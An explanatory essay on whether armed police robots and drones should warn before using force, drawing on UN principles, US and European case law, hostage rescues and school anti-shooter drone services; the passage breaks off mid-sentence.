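# Verbal Warnings and Immediate Action in Autonomous Police Response Systems

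## What police response systems do and what a warning is for

Police response systems are robots, drones and fixed devices, together with their sensors and software, that police use to deal with a dangerous person. Most systems in service only watch and listen. Some can also broadcast speech, and a few can injure someone. Someone must decide, either beforehand or on the spot, whether a system that encounters an armed person first orders them to surrender or uses force immediately.

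In a hypothetical case, a small tracked robot pushes open a bedroom door. Inside, a man is holding a pistol, and a woman is sitting on the floor an arm's length from him. The robot has a camera, a loudspeaker and a canister of pepper gel, an irritant that stings the eyes shut. Officers are watching the video from behind their cars outside. If the loudspeaker plays "Police, put the gun down or we will use force", the man may put the gun down, or he may turn it on the woman. If the robot sprays the gel first, he may be blinded before he understands what has entered the room, or he may fire by reflex.

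The sentence from the loudspeaker is a warning, meaning a spoken order or announcement that force will follow unless the person complies. Using the gel without first giving a warning is immediate action. Human officers face the same choice, but an officer in that doorway could be shot while speaking. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari point out that agency policies and training assume an officer who is at the scene and may fear for their own safety, an assumption that doesn't hold when force is used from a distance. A robot can wait without putting an officer in the doorway, but the delay endangers the woman on the floor and anyone else within range of the pistol.

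### Where the seconds go

A response runs through eight steps: detect, identify, assess, obtain authority, warn, wait, act and stop.

Detection usually begins with an emergency call, after which the machine has to travel to the scene. In "drone as first responder" programmes, police launch drones from rooftop docks in response to calls. A drone made by Skydio, a large American supplier, can take off about 20 seconds after a dispatcher selects the call, according to Spider's Web's *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji* (2026). The average arrival time is 1 minute 33 seconds in Redmond, Washington, and 53 seconds in Brookhaven, Georgia. For an older programme in Chula Vista, California, Isaacs and colleagues report that drones reach life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes and ground units in 6.3. These figures measure when a camera arrives overhead, and getting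 inside a building takes longer. Spider's Web notes that help requiring a person on the scene may come no sooner than before.

Identifying means finding out who the person is and what they are holding. In Redmond, callers reported three teenagers in balaclavas waving what looked like rifles. The drone's camera showed that they were replicas, and officers knew this before they arrived. In Chula Vista, a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a lighter. Assessing means judging how soon somebody will be hurt. An imminent threat is an immediate danger of death or serious injury. Whether a pistol beside a hostage is an imminent threat depends on where it points and what the man holding it has just said.

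The person at the controls must then get authority to act, unless they already have it. Joh (2016) observes in *Policing Police Robots* that waiting for a human to approve or veto a machine's action may waste critical time. Her example is a military robot working out a counterattack in fractions of a second. A police standoff that lasts all evening seldom requires such speed, but the encounter in the bedroom could.

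A ten-word warning takes four seconds at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. The police or the designer choose how long the machine waits afterward. The warning and the wait together make up the warning interval, the time from the start of the warning to the moment force may be used. The machine then acts. To stop it, somebody must notice that the man has dropped the gun, end the force, and send in people to take hold of him.

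The steps can overlap. An operator can keep studying the man's hands while the loudspeaker plays, and a commander can decide at the same time. If the commander needs six seconds to approve the gel, a four-second order to surrender and two seconds to obey it fit within that time and delay nothing. A warning therefore delays the response only by the time it postpones force, which can be much less than the warning interval. Its other drawbacks, such as alerting the man that the police are at the door, have to be counted separately.

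### Who controls the force

Isaacs and colleagues describe robot autonomy as a spectrum. At one end, a person steers everything. In the middle, the machine carries out a task while a person watches and can override it. At the far end, the operator gives the machine a goal and it pursues that goal alone. The same robot can sit at different points for different tasks. A drone may fly itself, for example, but still need a person to trigger any use of force. The four forms of control below therefore concern the use of force, not how the machine moves.

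In a remote-controlled system, a person steers the machine and triggers any force. Nearly every police robot known to have used force was remote-controlled, including the bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police armed with explosive in 2016. Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* notes that officers drove it with a joystick. Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs* describes a milder case in Sacramento County, California, where deputies had cornered a wanted man in a garage. He had stopped answering negotiators, and a drone's camera showed him lying on the floor with one hand hidden and a knife in the other. A pilot attached a strong magnet to the drone and pulled the knife out of his hand, and deputies then went in. The sheriff's office called it the first known use of a drone to disarm an armed suspect.

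In a human-authorised system, the machine finds the target and proposes force, and a person must approve it. The nearest police example is the Chinese AnBot. Joh describes it as able to patrol independently and, on a remote operator's command, to grab people with a mechanical arm or use an electric shock device. However, Joh does not mention the machine proposing force, so AnBot may be a self-driving robot with a remote-controlled weapon.

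A supervised system acts by itself unless a person stops it, and police already have such systems for flying drones. In a 2026 conference talk reported in Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said that a drone able to navigate from its dock, avoid obstacles and return turns its pilot into a manager of the mission. He said that a fleet of 168 drones with a pilot each would need a gymnasium full of people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also describes programmes in which one operator flies several drones at once. Flying drones this way involves no force, but it affects decisions about force, because an operator with six video feeds will either need longer than an operator with one to understand what is happening in a bedroom, or will approve what the software suggests without understanding it.

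A fully autonomous system selects a person and applies force with no human decision at that moment. No police force is known to have such a system. Police come closest to full autonomy in patrolling. Isaacs and colleagues cite the Knightscope K5, a security robot that can patrol without human supervision and that New York's police chose for Times Square. It carries cameras and sensors, and it patrols without a weapon.

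As of early December 2026, police use remote-controlled force, though rarely in most countries. They may have something like human-authorised force in AnBot. Supervised and fully autonomous systems do police work only where no force is involved, and no armed autonomous police system is publicly known.

Haiti is an exception, because security forces and private contractors there have attacked gangs with quadcopters carrying explosives. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, almost nine per operation, in a statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2026). Sixty of the dead were civilians, 17 of them children, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026). Human Rights Watch thinks some of the strikes were deliberate unlawful killings, a charge that makes sense only if people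 chose the targets. Boston 25 News' *Thousands demonstrate in Haiti’s capital to praise Bukele and Salvadoran troops* reports that in November marchers in the capital were still calling for "the drones and the dogs", the dogs being newly arrived robots.

In the United States, police and vendors are moving slowly towards armed machines and sometimes reversing course. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that New Orleans police posted a draft drone manual in June 2026 that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval, then replaced it on 1 July with one that forbids them. At a few schools, remote pilots can fly Campus Guardian Angel drones carrying pepper gel (KERA News, *3 states are testing out drones*, 2026). At the end of November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots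 Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. That is somewhat too strong, since federal aviation rules prohibit drones with a "dangerous weapon", and Guariglia himself told 404 Media that he could not see how arming police drones would be legal. But aviation rules do not cover ground robots. San Francisco's 2022 policy does, though EFF faults it for barring only deadly force. That leaves out less-lethal force, such as pepper spray and electric shocks, which is meant to stop a person without killing but can still kill.

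### What a warning does, and what it gives away

A warning first identifies the police to the person being warned. People can largely recognize a human officer by the uniform. But a quadcopter in a hallway could belong to anybody, and a frightened householder with a gun has no reason to assume it belongs to the police, so announcing "police" matters more for a drone than for a uniformed officer.

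A warning also tells the man in the bedroom that he can still surrender and what he must do with the gun to surrender safely, which he may not know. His response gives the officers some evidence of what he intends. Lowering the weapon is strong evidence that he means to surrender, but doing nothing is weaker evidence of defiance than it seems, because people who are deaf, drunk, asleep or unable to understand the language may not respond either. A rule that treats silence as defiance will punish them. Bystanders who hear the warning can also drop to the floor or move out of the line of fire.

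Fairness is also a reason to give a warning. Using force on someone without first telling them they could avoid it by obeying denies them a choice they ought to have had. Most people would think this unfair even if the warning would have changed nothing, and legal duties to warn rest partly on the same idea.

A warning also gives up time, position and surprise. During the warning interval the man can shoot, pull the woman in front of him or push a wardrobe against the door. He can tell from the sound where the machine is and which way the police mean to come in. Force that relies on surprise, such as a jet of gel to the eyes, works less well once he has heard it is coming. Another danger is provocation risk, the chance that the warning itself causes the attack. A man with no settled plan to shoot may hear that force is seconds away and decide he must shoot now.

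A machine can give away some of these things just by being seen. In Denver, a drone pilot searching a house used the rotors' downdraft to blow a curtain aside and uncovered a man who, according to police, surrendered after seeing the drone. In Greensboro, North Carolina, in 2012, a man who had fired at an officer's car and gone back indoors found a small police robot in his house, picked it up and slammed it on the floor until it stopped working. Police Magazine's *Robots at the Ready* (2012) reports that officers then moved a bigger robot just inside the front door and talked to him through it for the rest of the evening. Two incidents can't show how often people give up, but Greensboro does show how using a machine differs from sending in an officer. The police lost the element of surprise and a robot, but no officer was hurt, so they could try again.

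### Three kinds of incident

How these gains and losses balance depends on what the armed person is doing.

If an active shooter is given a four-second warning followed by a two-second wait, he may keep firing for those six seconds, and he almost certainly knows already that the police want him to stop. But the warning might still reveal a mistake. A person with a gun in a school corridor could be a plain-clothes officer or an armed parent, and a shout may be the quickest way to find out.

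A hostage-taker threatens people but may not have hurt anyone, and time often helps in these situations. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that robots could buy time for trained negotiators by allowing police to hold their fire. Police robots have even delivered pizza during negotiations, according to Brookings. But once talks have failed and police have decided to use force, a warning would alert someone who can kill a hostage in a second. Police may therefore have grounds not to give one, even after hours of negotiation.

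A warning has the most to offer, and usually the least to lose, when an armed person has not attacked anyone. This group includes people who turn out to be unarmed, like the teenagers in Redmond and the man with the lighter. A system that acted immediately on the first report would have struck all four of them. A camera, not a spoken order, cleared up both incidents, so they support taking time to look, and they support warnings only if a warning creates that time.

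An incident can move through more than one of these kinds in a single evening. The Greensboro man was at first a neighbour on his porch with a firearm, calling to God. He then reportedly shot at an officer, shut himself in, broke a robot, talked, and came out to sit in a rocking chair, where a police dog and tactical officers seized him. Immediate action might have been defensible while he was firing, but not once he was in the chair. A system that classified the incident only once, when the first call came in, would have been wrong for most of the night.

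There are three main positions on what an autonomous police response system should do. The first is that a machine should warn before it uses force unless waiting would clearly lead to deaths, because it has no life to protect and its operators may be mistaken about what they see. The second is that a machine that can stop someone from killing should do so at once, because a warning delays help for the victim and gives the attacker a choice. The third is that software should not make this decision at all. Some who hold this view would also, for now, forbid police to use force through robots, including less-lethal force, as Policing Project's *Force* proposes.

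## The case for warning first

People who want police machines to warn before using force can point out that human officers already have to do so unless something excuses them. Most of the legal disagreement is about the excuses. One of the most important is the officer's own safety, which supporters argue does not apply to a robot.

### Principle 10, clause by clause

The best-known international statement of the rule is Principle 10 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana as guidance for governments, not as a treaty. Under Principle 10, officers who are about to use firearms must identify themselves as police and give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, "with sufficient time for the warning to be observed". They may skip the warning if it would unduly put them at risk,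 create a risk of death or serious harm to somebody else, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless in the circumstances.

The duty to warn arises only where Principle 9 already permits shooting, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. It therefore applies when a life is already in danger, and a warning can't make an unlawful shooting lawful. A warning also helps to settle whether Principle 9 permits shooting at all, because telling a man to put his gun down is often the easiest way to find out whether less extreme means will work.

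Identification is a separate duty from the threat, so an officer who shouts only "Drop it or I'll shoot" hasn't met it.

The warning must also make clear that the police intend to shoot. "Police, put the gun down" is only a command, because it leaves out what happens if the man doesn't comply. It takes two seconds to say, and adding "or we will use force" takes two more. A designer could save those two extra seconds only by removing the part that makes the message a warning.

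"Observed" could mean noticed or obeyed, but "obeyed" is the more natural reading. If noticing were enough, an officer could fire as soon as the warning ended, and it would be odd to ask for "sufficient time". On the more natural reading, the person needs long enough to comply, so the wait after the warning is part of the duty.

The warning rule has different exceptions for officers and for other people. Officers may skip a warning for their own safety only if it would "unduly" add to their danger, which implies that they must accept some danger as part of the job. The exception for other people has no such qualifier and applies whenever the warning itself would create a risk of death or serious harm. A hostage whose captor has a pistol is already in danger, so this exception applies only if a warning would add to that danger, either by delaying the response or by provoking the captor.

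A warning may well be pointless for an active shooter. A spoken warning to a deaf man is pointless because he can't hear it, but it would be perverse if his deafness made shooting him easier to justify. An officer can warn by voice or gesture, and a machine can also display a lit sign or repeat the message in several languages, so its designer can seldom claim that no warning could have got through.

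Principle 10 covers only firearms, so it doesn't apply to the pepper gel on the robot in the bedroom. Principle 4 partly fills this gap. It requires officers to use non-violent means first, as far as possible, and allows force of any kind only if other means remain ineffective or have no prospect of working. A spoken order is a non-violent means, so Principle 4 supports a warning as one thing to try before less-lethal force. Unlike Principle 10, it doesn't specifically require officers to identify themselves, warn that they intend to use force, and give the person time to respond.

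### "Where feasible"

American law has a looser version, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in 1974, Memphis police officer Elton Hymon went behind a house after a report of a prowler. Using a flashlight, he saw the face and hands of someone crouching at a fence and was "reasonably sure" that the person was unarmed. He called "police, halt". Edward Garner, who was 15, began to climb the fence, and Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. The justices ruled that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have probable cause to believe the suspect is dangerous, the force is necessary, and, "where feasible, some warning has been given".

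Hymon had shouted before he fired, and the Tennessee statute he relied on required officers to give notice of an intended arrest. Neither the shout nor the statute justified the shooting, because Garner threatened nobody. DLG Learning Center's *Hatchet Held Low, Harm Not Imminent* describes a similar 2026 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A man suspected of an attempted break-in ignored repeated orders to drop a hatchet, but he was moving away and made no threatening gesture. The judges held that clearly established law prohibited deadly force against him. A machine that treats an ignored warning as permission to fire would therefore break the law on deadly force.

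The Supreme Court didn't say what makes a warning feasible, so lower courts have had to work that out from the seconds available. The Eleventh Circuit's *Sharon Powell v. Jennifer Snook* (2022) has unusually exact figures. Just after midnight in June 2016, a caller in Henry County, Georgia, reported screams and gunshots. The emergency operator left out part of her directions, and police went to the wrong house. Three officers walked up a long, dark driveway with their patrol cars' blue lights off. The dogs woke the couple inside, who thought there was a prowler. William David Powell took a pistol, opened the garage door, which takes 8.8 seconds, and walked out for about nine seconds with the gun pointing at the ground. He stopped, faced the path where Sergeant Patrick Snook stood in the dark, and began to raise the pistol. About one second later, Snook fired three rifle shots. By the account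 of Powell's wife, which the judges had to accept at that stage, nobody had spoken before the shots. Powell died the next day.

The judges held that a warning wasn't feasible in the last second, which is hard to dispute because nobody can speak a useful sentence in a second, let alone obey one. The other 17.8 seconds are harder to judge. The judges accepted that a reasonable officer could have waited to see what Powell did with the pistol before drawing attention to himself and possibly escalating the situation. They conceded that, in hindsight, waiting may have been a mistake.

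Snook won, though, because of qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal lawsuits unless earlier law clearly forbade what they did. No earlier case had clearly required an officer to warn an armed man at the earliest possible moment. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether the Constitution ought to require such a warning, and its ruling doesn't establish that Snook had no duty to speak during those 17.8 seconds.

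American courts often resolve cases about warnings without deciding whether the warning was adequate. Wallentine's *Qualified Immunity* describes a 2026 decision about a Houston officer who yelled "Show me your hands" at a man wanted on firearms-related warrants and fired before finishing the command. The man's family argued that a warning nobody has time to obey is meaningless, which would be a strong argument under Principle 10. The appeals court never ruled on that argument, because the officer was immune without an earlier case close enough to put the officer on notice. The decision therefore gives other officers little guidance on whether firing before finishing a warning is lawful.

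Courts do deny officers immunity when the danger is weak or there is ample time to warn. *Williams v. City of Canton, OH* (2026), the State Bar of Michigan's summary of a Sixth Circuit ruling, describes a man who was firing celebratory shots into the air at midnight on New Year's Day. An officer shot him six times through a patio fence. Taking the facts most favourable to the dead man's side, the judges refused the officer immunity. They knew of no case allowing police to shoot without warning to stop a misdemeanour that threatened nobody. A jury still has to decide whether the man turned the rifle towards the officer. In an older Texas case, police found a suicidal teenager, Ryan Cole, holding a handgun to his own head. According to court documents quoted in The Texas Lawbook, he never pointed it at the officers, and they "had the time and opportunity to give a warning". Those officers were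 also denied immunity before trial.

### Whether the earlier seconds count

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected judging police force by looking only at the last second before a shot. Under that approach, an officer's failure to warn would almost always be excusable. The officer could say nothing for a minute and then truthfully plead that there was no time left to speak.

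Roberto Felix, a traffic officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls linked to his rental car. When Barnes started to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, shouted twice at him not to move, and shot him. Two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found that Felix was in danger. The Supreme Court held that the inquiry "has no time limit" and that a court must also consider relevant earlier events. It gave the officer's warnings as an example of what may count. The justices did not decide whether courts should hold it against an officer that he created the danger, for instance by jumping onto a moving car.

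In September 2025, the Fifth Circuit considered the whole stop in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) and again found the shooting reasonable, relying heavily on the dangers of a driver who flees. Lawyers for Barnes's mother asked the Supreme Court to review the case a second time. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fomby and Fomby (2026) point out that the judge who wrote this opinion had written in 2024 that he would find a violation if he could consider all the circumstances. They are advocates for one side, but the judge did reverse his position. His reversal suggests that a rule about which moments courts must consider settles little by itself, because judges still have to decide how much an officer's earlier silence matters.

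The earlier seconds matter more for a machine, because someone decided in advance that it would stay silent. American courts make allowances for frightened officers who must decide in an instant. A designer who programs a robot never to speak before spraying makes that choice perhaps months earlier, with time to take advice. The written rule may also be the city's policy, and American cities, unlike their officers, can't claim qualified immunity. So the case law that protected Snook is a poor guide to whether a police department would be protected if it programmed a machine to behave as he did.

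The nearest precedent for force rules written in advance comes from the 1992 siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, where the FBI gave its snipers special rules for shooting armed men. In *Harris v. Roderick* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused immunity to the sniper and held that officers must give a warning before using deadly force whenever practicable. A later ruling that writers on the siege often cite, *Idaho v. Horiuchi* (2001), allowed a state prosecution of the same sniper, but it is not a precedent because the court vacated it as moot after the prosecutor dropped the charge.

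### Police dogs

American police already use dogs that their handlers don't fully control. A dog trained to bite and hold will search a building out of its handler's sight and seize whoever it finds, even if that person isn't the suspect. In *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), a police dog looking for a burglar in Maryland bit a woman who had been asleep in her home. The Fourth Circuit held that it was already clear that sending a dog to seize someone without a spoken warning was unreasonable. In *Kuha v. City of Minnetonka* (2003), the Eighth Circuit held that a jury could find it unreasonable to use a bite-and-hold dog on a man hiding in long grass without first giving him a warning and a chance to surrender peacefully.

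These rulings support requiring machines to warn first in two ways. They concern force that isn't normally deadly, so their reasoning extends to the pepper gel, which Principle 10 doesn't cover. The warning also protects people the police don't know about. A handler who shouts a warning to a burglar in a dark house also warns the tenant upstairs, who can call back before the dog finds her. A robot searching a building for an armed man poses the same risk to bystanders, though its camera may show the operator who is in the room. The comparison with a dog weakens as the operator's view improves. It is closest for a supervised or fully autonomous system, because nobody may be watching the camera feed when the machine acts.

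A robot can also wait at a bedroom door for ten seconds while the person inside hears a warning, which a police dog can't do once its handler has released it.

### What changes when no officer is in the doorway

The argument that a machine should warn more often than an officer rests on the officer's safety. The law excuses an officer's silence largely because speaking can get the officer killed. The Eleventh Circuit gave that reason for refusing to require a warning in every case, noting that a warning "might easily have cost the officer his life". A robot has no life to lose, and an operator behind a car or in another building isn't in the line of fire. On this argument, the reason for the safety exception is therefore absent, and the duty to warn applies even when an officer could lawfully have stayed silent.

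The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued in a 2016 paper on robots and police force that the law permits officers to defend themselves, but a robot has no self to defend. That point underlies the argument for patience, but Asaro called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force on people at all, partly because he doubted that software could apply the legal tests. One can accept his point about self-defence without accepting that conclusion.

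Older law gives the argument some support. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on changes in technology when it struck down Tennessee's rule on fleeing suspects. The common-law rule, which let officers kill any fleeing felon, dated from a time when deadly force meant a hand-to-hand struggle that also put the officer in danger. Once handguns let police kill from a distance, the same rule allowed something much harsher. A remotely operated weapon separates the officer from the suspect even further. If the common-law rule needed revising once officers had handguns, a rule that assumes an officer is in the doorway probably needs revising when no officer is there.

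The Powell case shows how much the change could help. Suppose a small robot had stood on the path instead of Snook, with the officers well back behind cover. Powell raised his pistol 17.8 seconds after the garage door began to move, which was long enough for a loudspeaker to play a four-second warning four times. If he had shot at the voice, the police would have lost only a robot. He had armed himself because he thought there was a prowler, so hearing the word "police" might well have made him lower the gun. He might not have believed it, since he hadn't called the police and had no reason to expect them. Even so, Snook's reason for keeping quiet wouldn't have applied to a robot.

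This version depends on the officers being behind cover. In the real case, two officers were in front of the house and a third had gone round the back. A robot on the path would have changed little if they had stayed where they were, since a man who fires at a loudspeaker can hit whoever is standing near it. The exception for officers' safety stops applying only if the police keep the distance that the robot allows, because officers who follow directly behind it are still at risk.

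Losing a robot can endanger people who depend on it, even though the robot's survival has no moral weight of its own. The Greensboro police could replace the robot they lost. But if a robot is the only thing in the room that could stop a man from shooting a hostage, a warning that gets the robot shot also leaves the hostage unprotected.

Actual incidents support part of the argument. In Greensboro, the replacement robot let police keep talking from a spot where they could hardly have put an officer. In Albuquerque in 2014, police used a robot to release chemical irritants into a motel room where a man with a gun had barricaded himself, and he surrendered without being shot. The gas brought him out, although people sometimes cite the case as proof that robots end standoffs peacefully. The case shows that a machine can take an officer's place at a dangerous door, but it supports using less-lethal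 force early just as well as it supports warning first.

Repeating a warning doesn't guarantee a result either. The person may be asleep or may not believe that the voice belongs to the police, and whether people obey machines at all is an empirical question. The argument shows only that if the armed person is alone and the police have kept everyone out of range, the safety of officers or bystanders doesn't justify failing to warn. Ryan Cole, who was holding the gun to his own head, would have been the clearest candidate for a machine that could keep talking, provided that the officers and everyone else stayed behind cover.

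### When someone else is in the room

But Principle 10 allows officers to skip the warning when giving one would create a risk of death or serious harm to other people, and replacing the officer with a robot doesn't make the woman on the bedroom floor any safer. The man needs about the same time to turn the pistol on her whether an officer or a robot gives the warning, and experiments on reaction time suggest that this time is short.

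European judges have been reluctant to fault police for using surprise to save hostages. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, force that may kill must be "absolutely necessary", and the European Court of Human Rights examines how the authorities planned an operation as well as the shooting itself. In *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997), a man had held his fiancée at gunpoint in their flat. Police negotiated through the day and then sent in a special unit with tear gas and submachine guns. He fired at the officers and at her, the officers fired many times, and the couple both died. The court found no violation of the right to life, but only by five votes to four, so police planning a similar rescue can't be confident of the same result.

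*Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) arose from the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, in which gunmen held more than 900 people. Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas into the hall without warning and then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas. The court accepted the decision to end the siege by force and to use the gas, but it found a violation in how the authorities planned and carried out the rescue that followed, including poor preparation for evacuating and treating the hostages. A warning would have defeated the purpose of the gas, and the court didn't require one. The deaths also show that a substance meant only to put people to sleep can kill many of them.

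So the law that supports a warning in the driveway may allow the machine to act without one in the bedroom. This is a problem for the strictest warn-first view, which holds that a machine should speak unless waiting would *clearly* lead to deaths. Principle 10 requires less, allowing silence if a warning would create a risk of death or serious harm to somebody else. Defenders of the stricter test usually argue that the machine can risk waiting. That is a good reason to discount danger to the machine, but not to make a hostage bear more risk than she would if a human officer were at the door, and I can't see another reason in the law for doing so. A warn-first rule based on this argument would drop the exception for the machine's safety and leave the exception for everyone else's unchanged.

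The police can still give a warning before a rescue if they do it early enough. During hours of talks, negotiators can tell the man who they are, how to surrender, and that they will use force if he starts to hurt her, without revealing when they will come in. After *Barnes*, an American court could consider those earlier statements when judging a silent entry. A robot that opens the bedroom door without speaking may therefore be acting against a man who has already had several warnings. The hardest cases are those in which the robot arrives before anyone has had a chance to warn him.

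## The case for acting at once when lives are in danger

People who want police machines to act at once and people who want them to warn first both start from the fact that a robot has no life to lose. An officer may stop outside a classroom because the gunman inside can shoot through the door. A robot has no reason to stop there, so it can go in and use force sooner. Justin Marston, whose company puts drones in schools, said in Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* that a "lump of plastic" can take risks people can't.

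On this view, every second spent on a warning puts the victims at further risk. Suppose a gunman in a corridor hits one person every ten seconds. In the six seconds it takes to give a short order and wait for a response, he would hit 0.6 people on average. The order would only give him a chance to surrender that he already had. Supporters also object that a warning lets the attacker decide whether the next person lives. They think any risk should fall on him rather than on the people he is shooting at.

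The argument for acting at once is strongest when a gunman is firing and the police are sure who he is. American police already have separate tactics for active shooters and barricaded suspects, and supporters of immediate action rely heavily on the active-shooter tactics.

### Go in, or contain and negotiate

For most of their history, American police responded to an active shooter by securing a perimeter and calling in a specially armed and trained SWAT team, and sometimes negotiators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) dates the change to the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School. Since then, the accepted practice has been for the first officers on the scene to go straight to the gunman with whatever weapons they have, passing injured people if necessary. Stopping him takes priority over everything else, including the officers' own safety.

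Police still negotiate with a barricaded suspect, meaning an armed person who has shut himself in and has nobody within reach to hurt. They surround the place, keep other people away, and can usually let hours pass while they talk.

A gunman who can reach victims is an active shooter rather than a barricaded one, even when he isn't firing. The U.S. Department of Justice reviewed the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, where officers began treating the gunman as barricaded and took 77 minutes to stop him. Its reviewers wrote that police should never treat an active shooter with access to victims as barricaded. They told officers to judge by what he has just done and what he is likely to do next, so a gunman who goes quiet in a classroom full of children is still an active shooter.

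Reviewers haven't always been so strict. At the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, police waited three hours before they killed the gunman, and PBS reports that an outside review found they had mostly followed best practice. The incident commander that night, John Mina, later helped lead the much harsher Uvalde review. Expert opinion has shifted most on cases where a gunman has killed people, stopped shooting and kept hostages. The active-shooter rule fits the man in the bedroom even less, because he hasn't shot anyone.

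Officers who followed the rule have sometimes ended attacks quickly. Within three minutes of arriving at the Covenant School in Nashville in 2023, police killed an attacker who was firing from a window, according to Von Quednow in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*. At a school in Oxford, Michigan, in 2021, officers coming down a hallway met a 15-year-old who had killed four students. He put his hands up, and they took his gun.

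The Oxford arrest shows a gap in the argument from doctrine. Officers learn to go in without waiting, but that doesn't mean they must keep silent. An officer can shout while running down a corridor, and a drone can play a recording while it flies. The old perimeter tactics wasted minutes or hours, but a shout takes a few seconds, so anyone who says that even a shouted order leads to deaths needs evidence beyond the doctrine.

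### Surprise in a hostage rescue

Hostage rescuers keep quiet more because a warning would alert the captor than because it would take time. They try to reach him before he knows they are coming.

The best-known example is the Iranian Embassy siege in London in 1980. Six gunmen took 26 people hostage on 30 April, and police negotiated for six days. McAlister's *Revisiting Operation Nimrod 45 years later* describes how soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), the British Army's main anti-terrorist unit, waited nearby with authority to go in if a hostage came to harm. The National Army Museum's *Iranian Embassy siege* recounts that the gunmen nearly found out when their leader noticed a bulge in a wall, caused by hidden listening devices, and suspected an assault. Trevor Lock, a policeman among the hostages, calmed him down.

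On the sixth day the gunmen killed a hostage and pushed his body out of the building. SAS veteran Robin Horsfall told LADbible that the plan was for several teams to approach silently, set explosives on the doors and windows, detonate them together and all enter at once. But almost immediately a soldier coming down the back of the building got tangled in his ropes, somebody broke a window, and the gunmen realised what was happening. The team below couldn't use explosives with a colleague hanging above them, so they broke in with sledgehammers. The assault took 17 minutes and freed 19 hostages. Another hostage died during the assault, and two were injured.

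The plan shows that surprise gives rescuers a few seconds in which they must stop every gunman who could shoot a hostage. Nobody can tell from one siege how many hostages the remaining surprise saved, or whether the broken window led to a death. The soldiers also had stun grenades, superior numbers and months of training.

Surprise is a good reason for a police robot to stay silent only if the force that follows is likely to work at once. Suppose a man with a pistol is in a bedroom with a woman, and a robot opens the door silently and sprays pepper gel. The silence gains the robot perhaps a second. If the gel blinds the man and he drops the pistol, the silence was worth it. If the gel misses, or he fires blind, the woman may be worse off than if the robot had stayed outside. A robot with pepper gel is much less certain to stop him at once than a team of soldiers would be.

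The embassy assault also came only after long talks and a killing, so people who cite it in favour of immediate action are defending action without warning as a last step.

### The Campus Guardian Angel drones

Mithril Defense, a private company in Austin, Texas, has stated one of the plainest public rules for choosing between talking and acting. Its service, Campus Guardian Angel, keeps small drones in boxes around a school and flies them at an attacker. Marston, the chief executive, founded the company with Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL. The police delay at Uvalde and the use of cheap drones in Ukraine helped inspire it.

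A response begins when a staff member presses a panic button or uses an app. In Austin, the team brings up a three-dimensional map of the building and the feeds from the school's cameras. One person tracks the attacker, another chooses the best camera views, and others talk to the police and to whoever raised the alarm. A tactical commander, typically someone who has done hostage rescues, directs the pilots, some of whom come from professional drone racing. King told Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that artificial intelligence doesn't operate the drones. The system is therefore remote-controlled and its rule is an instruction to people, though a programmer could give much the same instruction to a machine.

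The company aims to respond within 5 seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Marston told Central Florida Public Media (*Drones vs. active shooter*, 2026) that this speed is needed because most mass shootings are over in two minutes, while help takes three to eight minutes to arrive. These figures come from the seller, and the company's response times are measured from the alert, not the first shot. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant quoted in Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026), says that gunmen move very fast and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, so the attacker may have left before anyone works out where he was.

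The drone's response on arrival depends on what the person is doing. Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, told Geo News that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators use the drone's two-way radio to try to talk the child into putting the gun down. If the person is shooting people, he said, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel.

Six months earlier, Marston had described a different sequence in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025). He said the drones start with a siren and an order to drop the gun, lie down and surrender, then use pepper spray if the person refuses, and ram the person last. The Washington Times (2025) reported the same sequence for active shooters, with the addition of flash-bang grenades, and said that only a sworn school district officer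 could authorise force. By October 2026, Marston was saying that the company would ask the police for permission but wouldn't wait for it in an emergency. The company may have changed its rule, or its executives may have been simplifying for reporters. Either way, a school buying the system would need to know which version the pilots train on.

The company could probably keep the order to surrender without losing much, judging by its own targets. It allows 45 seconds between reaching the attacker and incapacitating him, so a four-second order fits easily if one drone plays it while another sprays. The attacker would then at least know how to make the drones stop. The order would sacrifice little surprise, because the drones already use a siren and a strobe light. The siren is a bigger problem because the attacker couldn't hear the order over it, so pilots would have to silence it for those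 four seconds.

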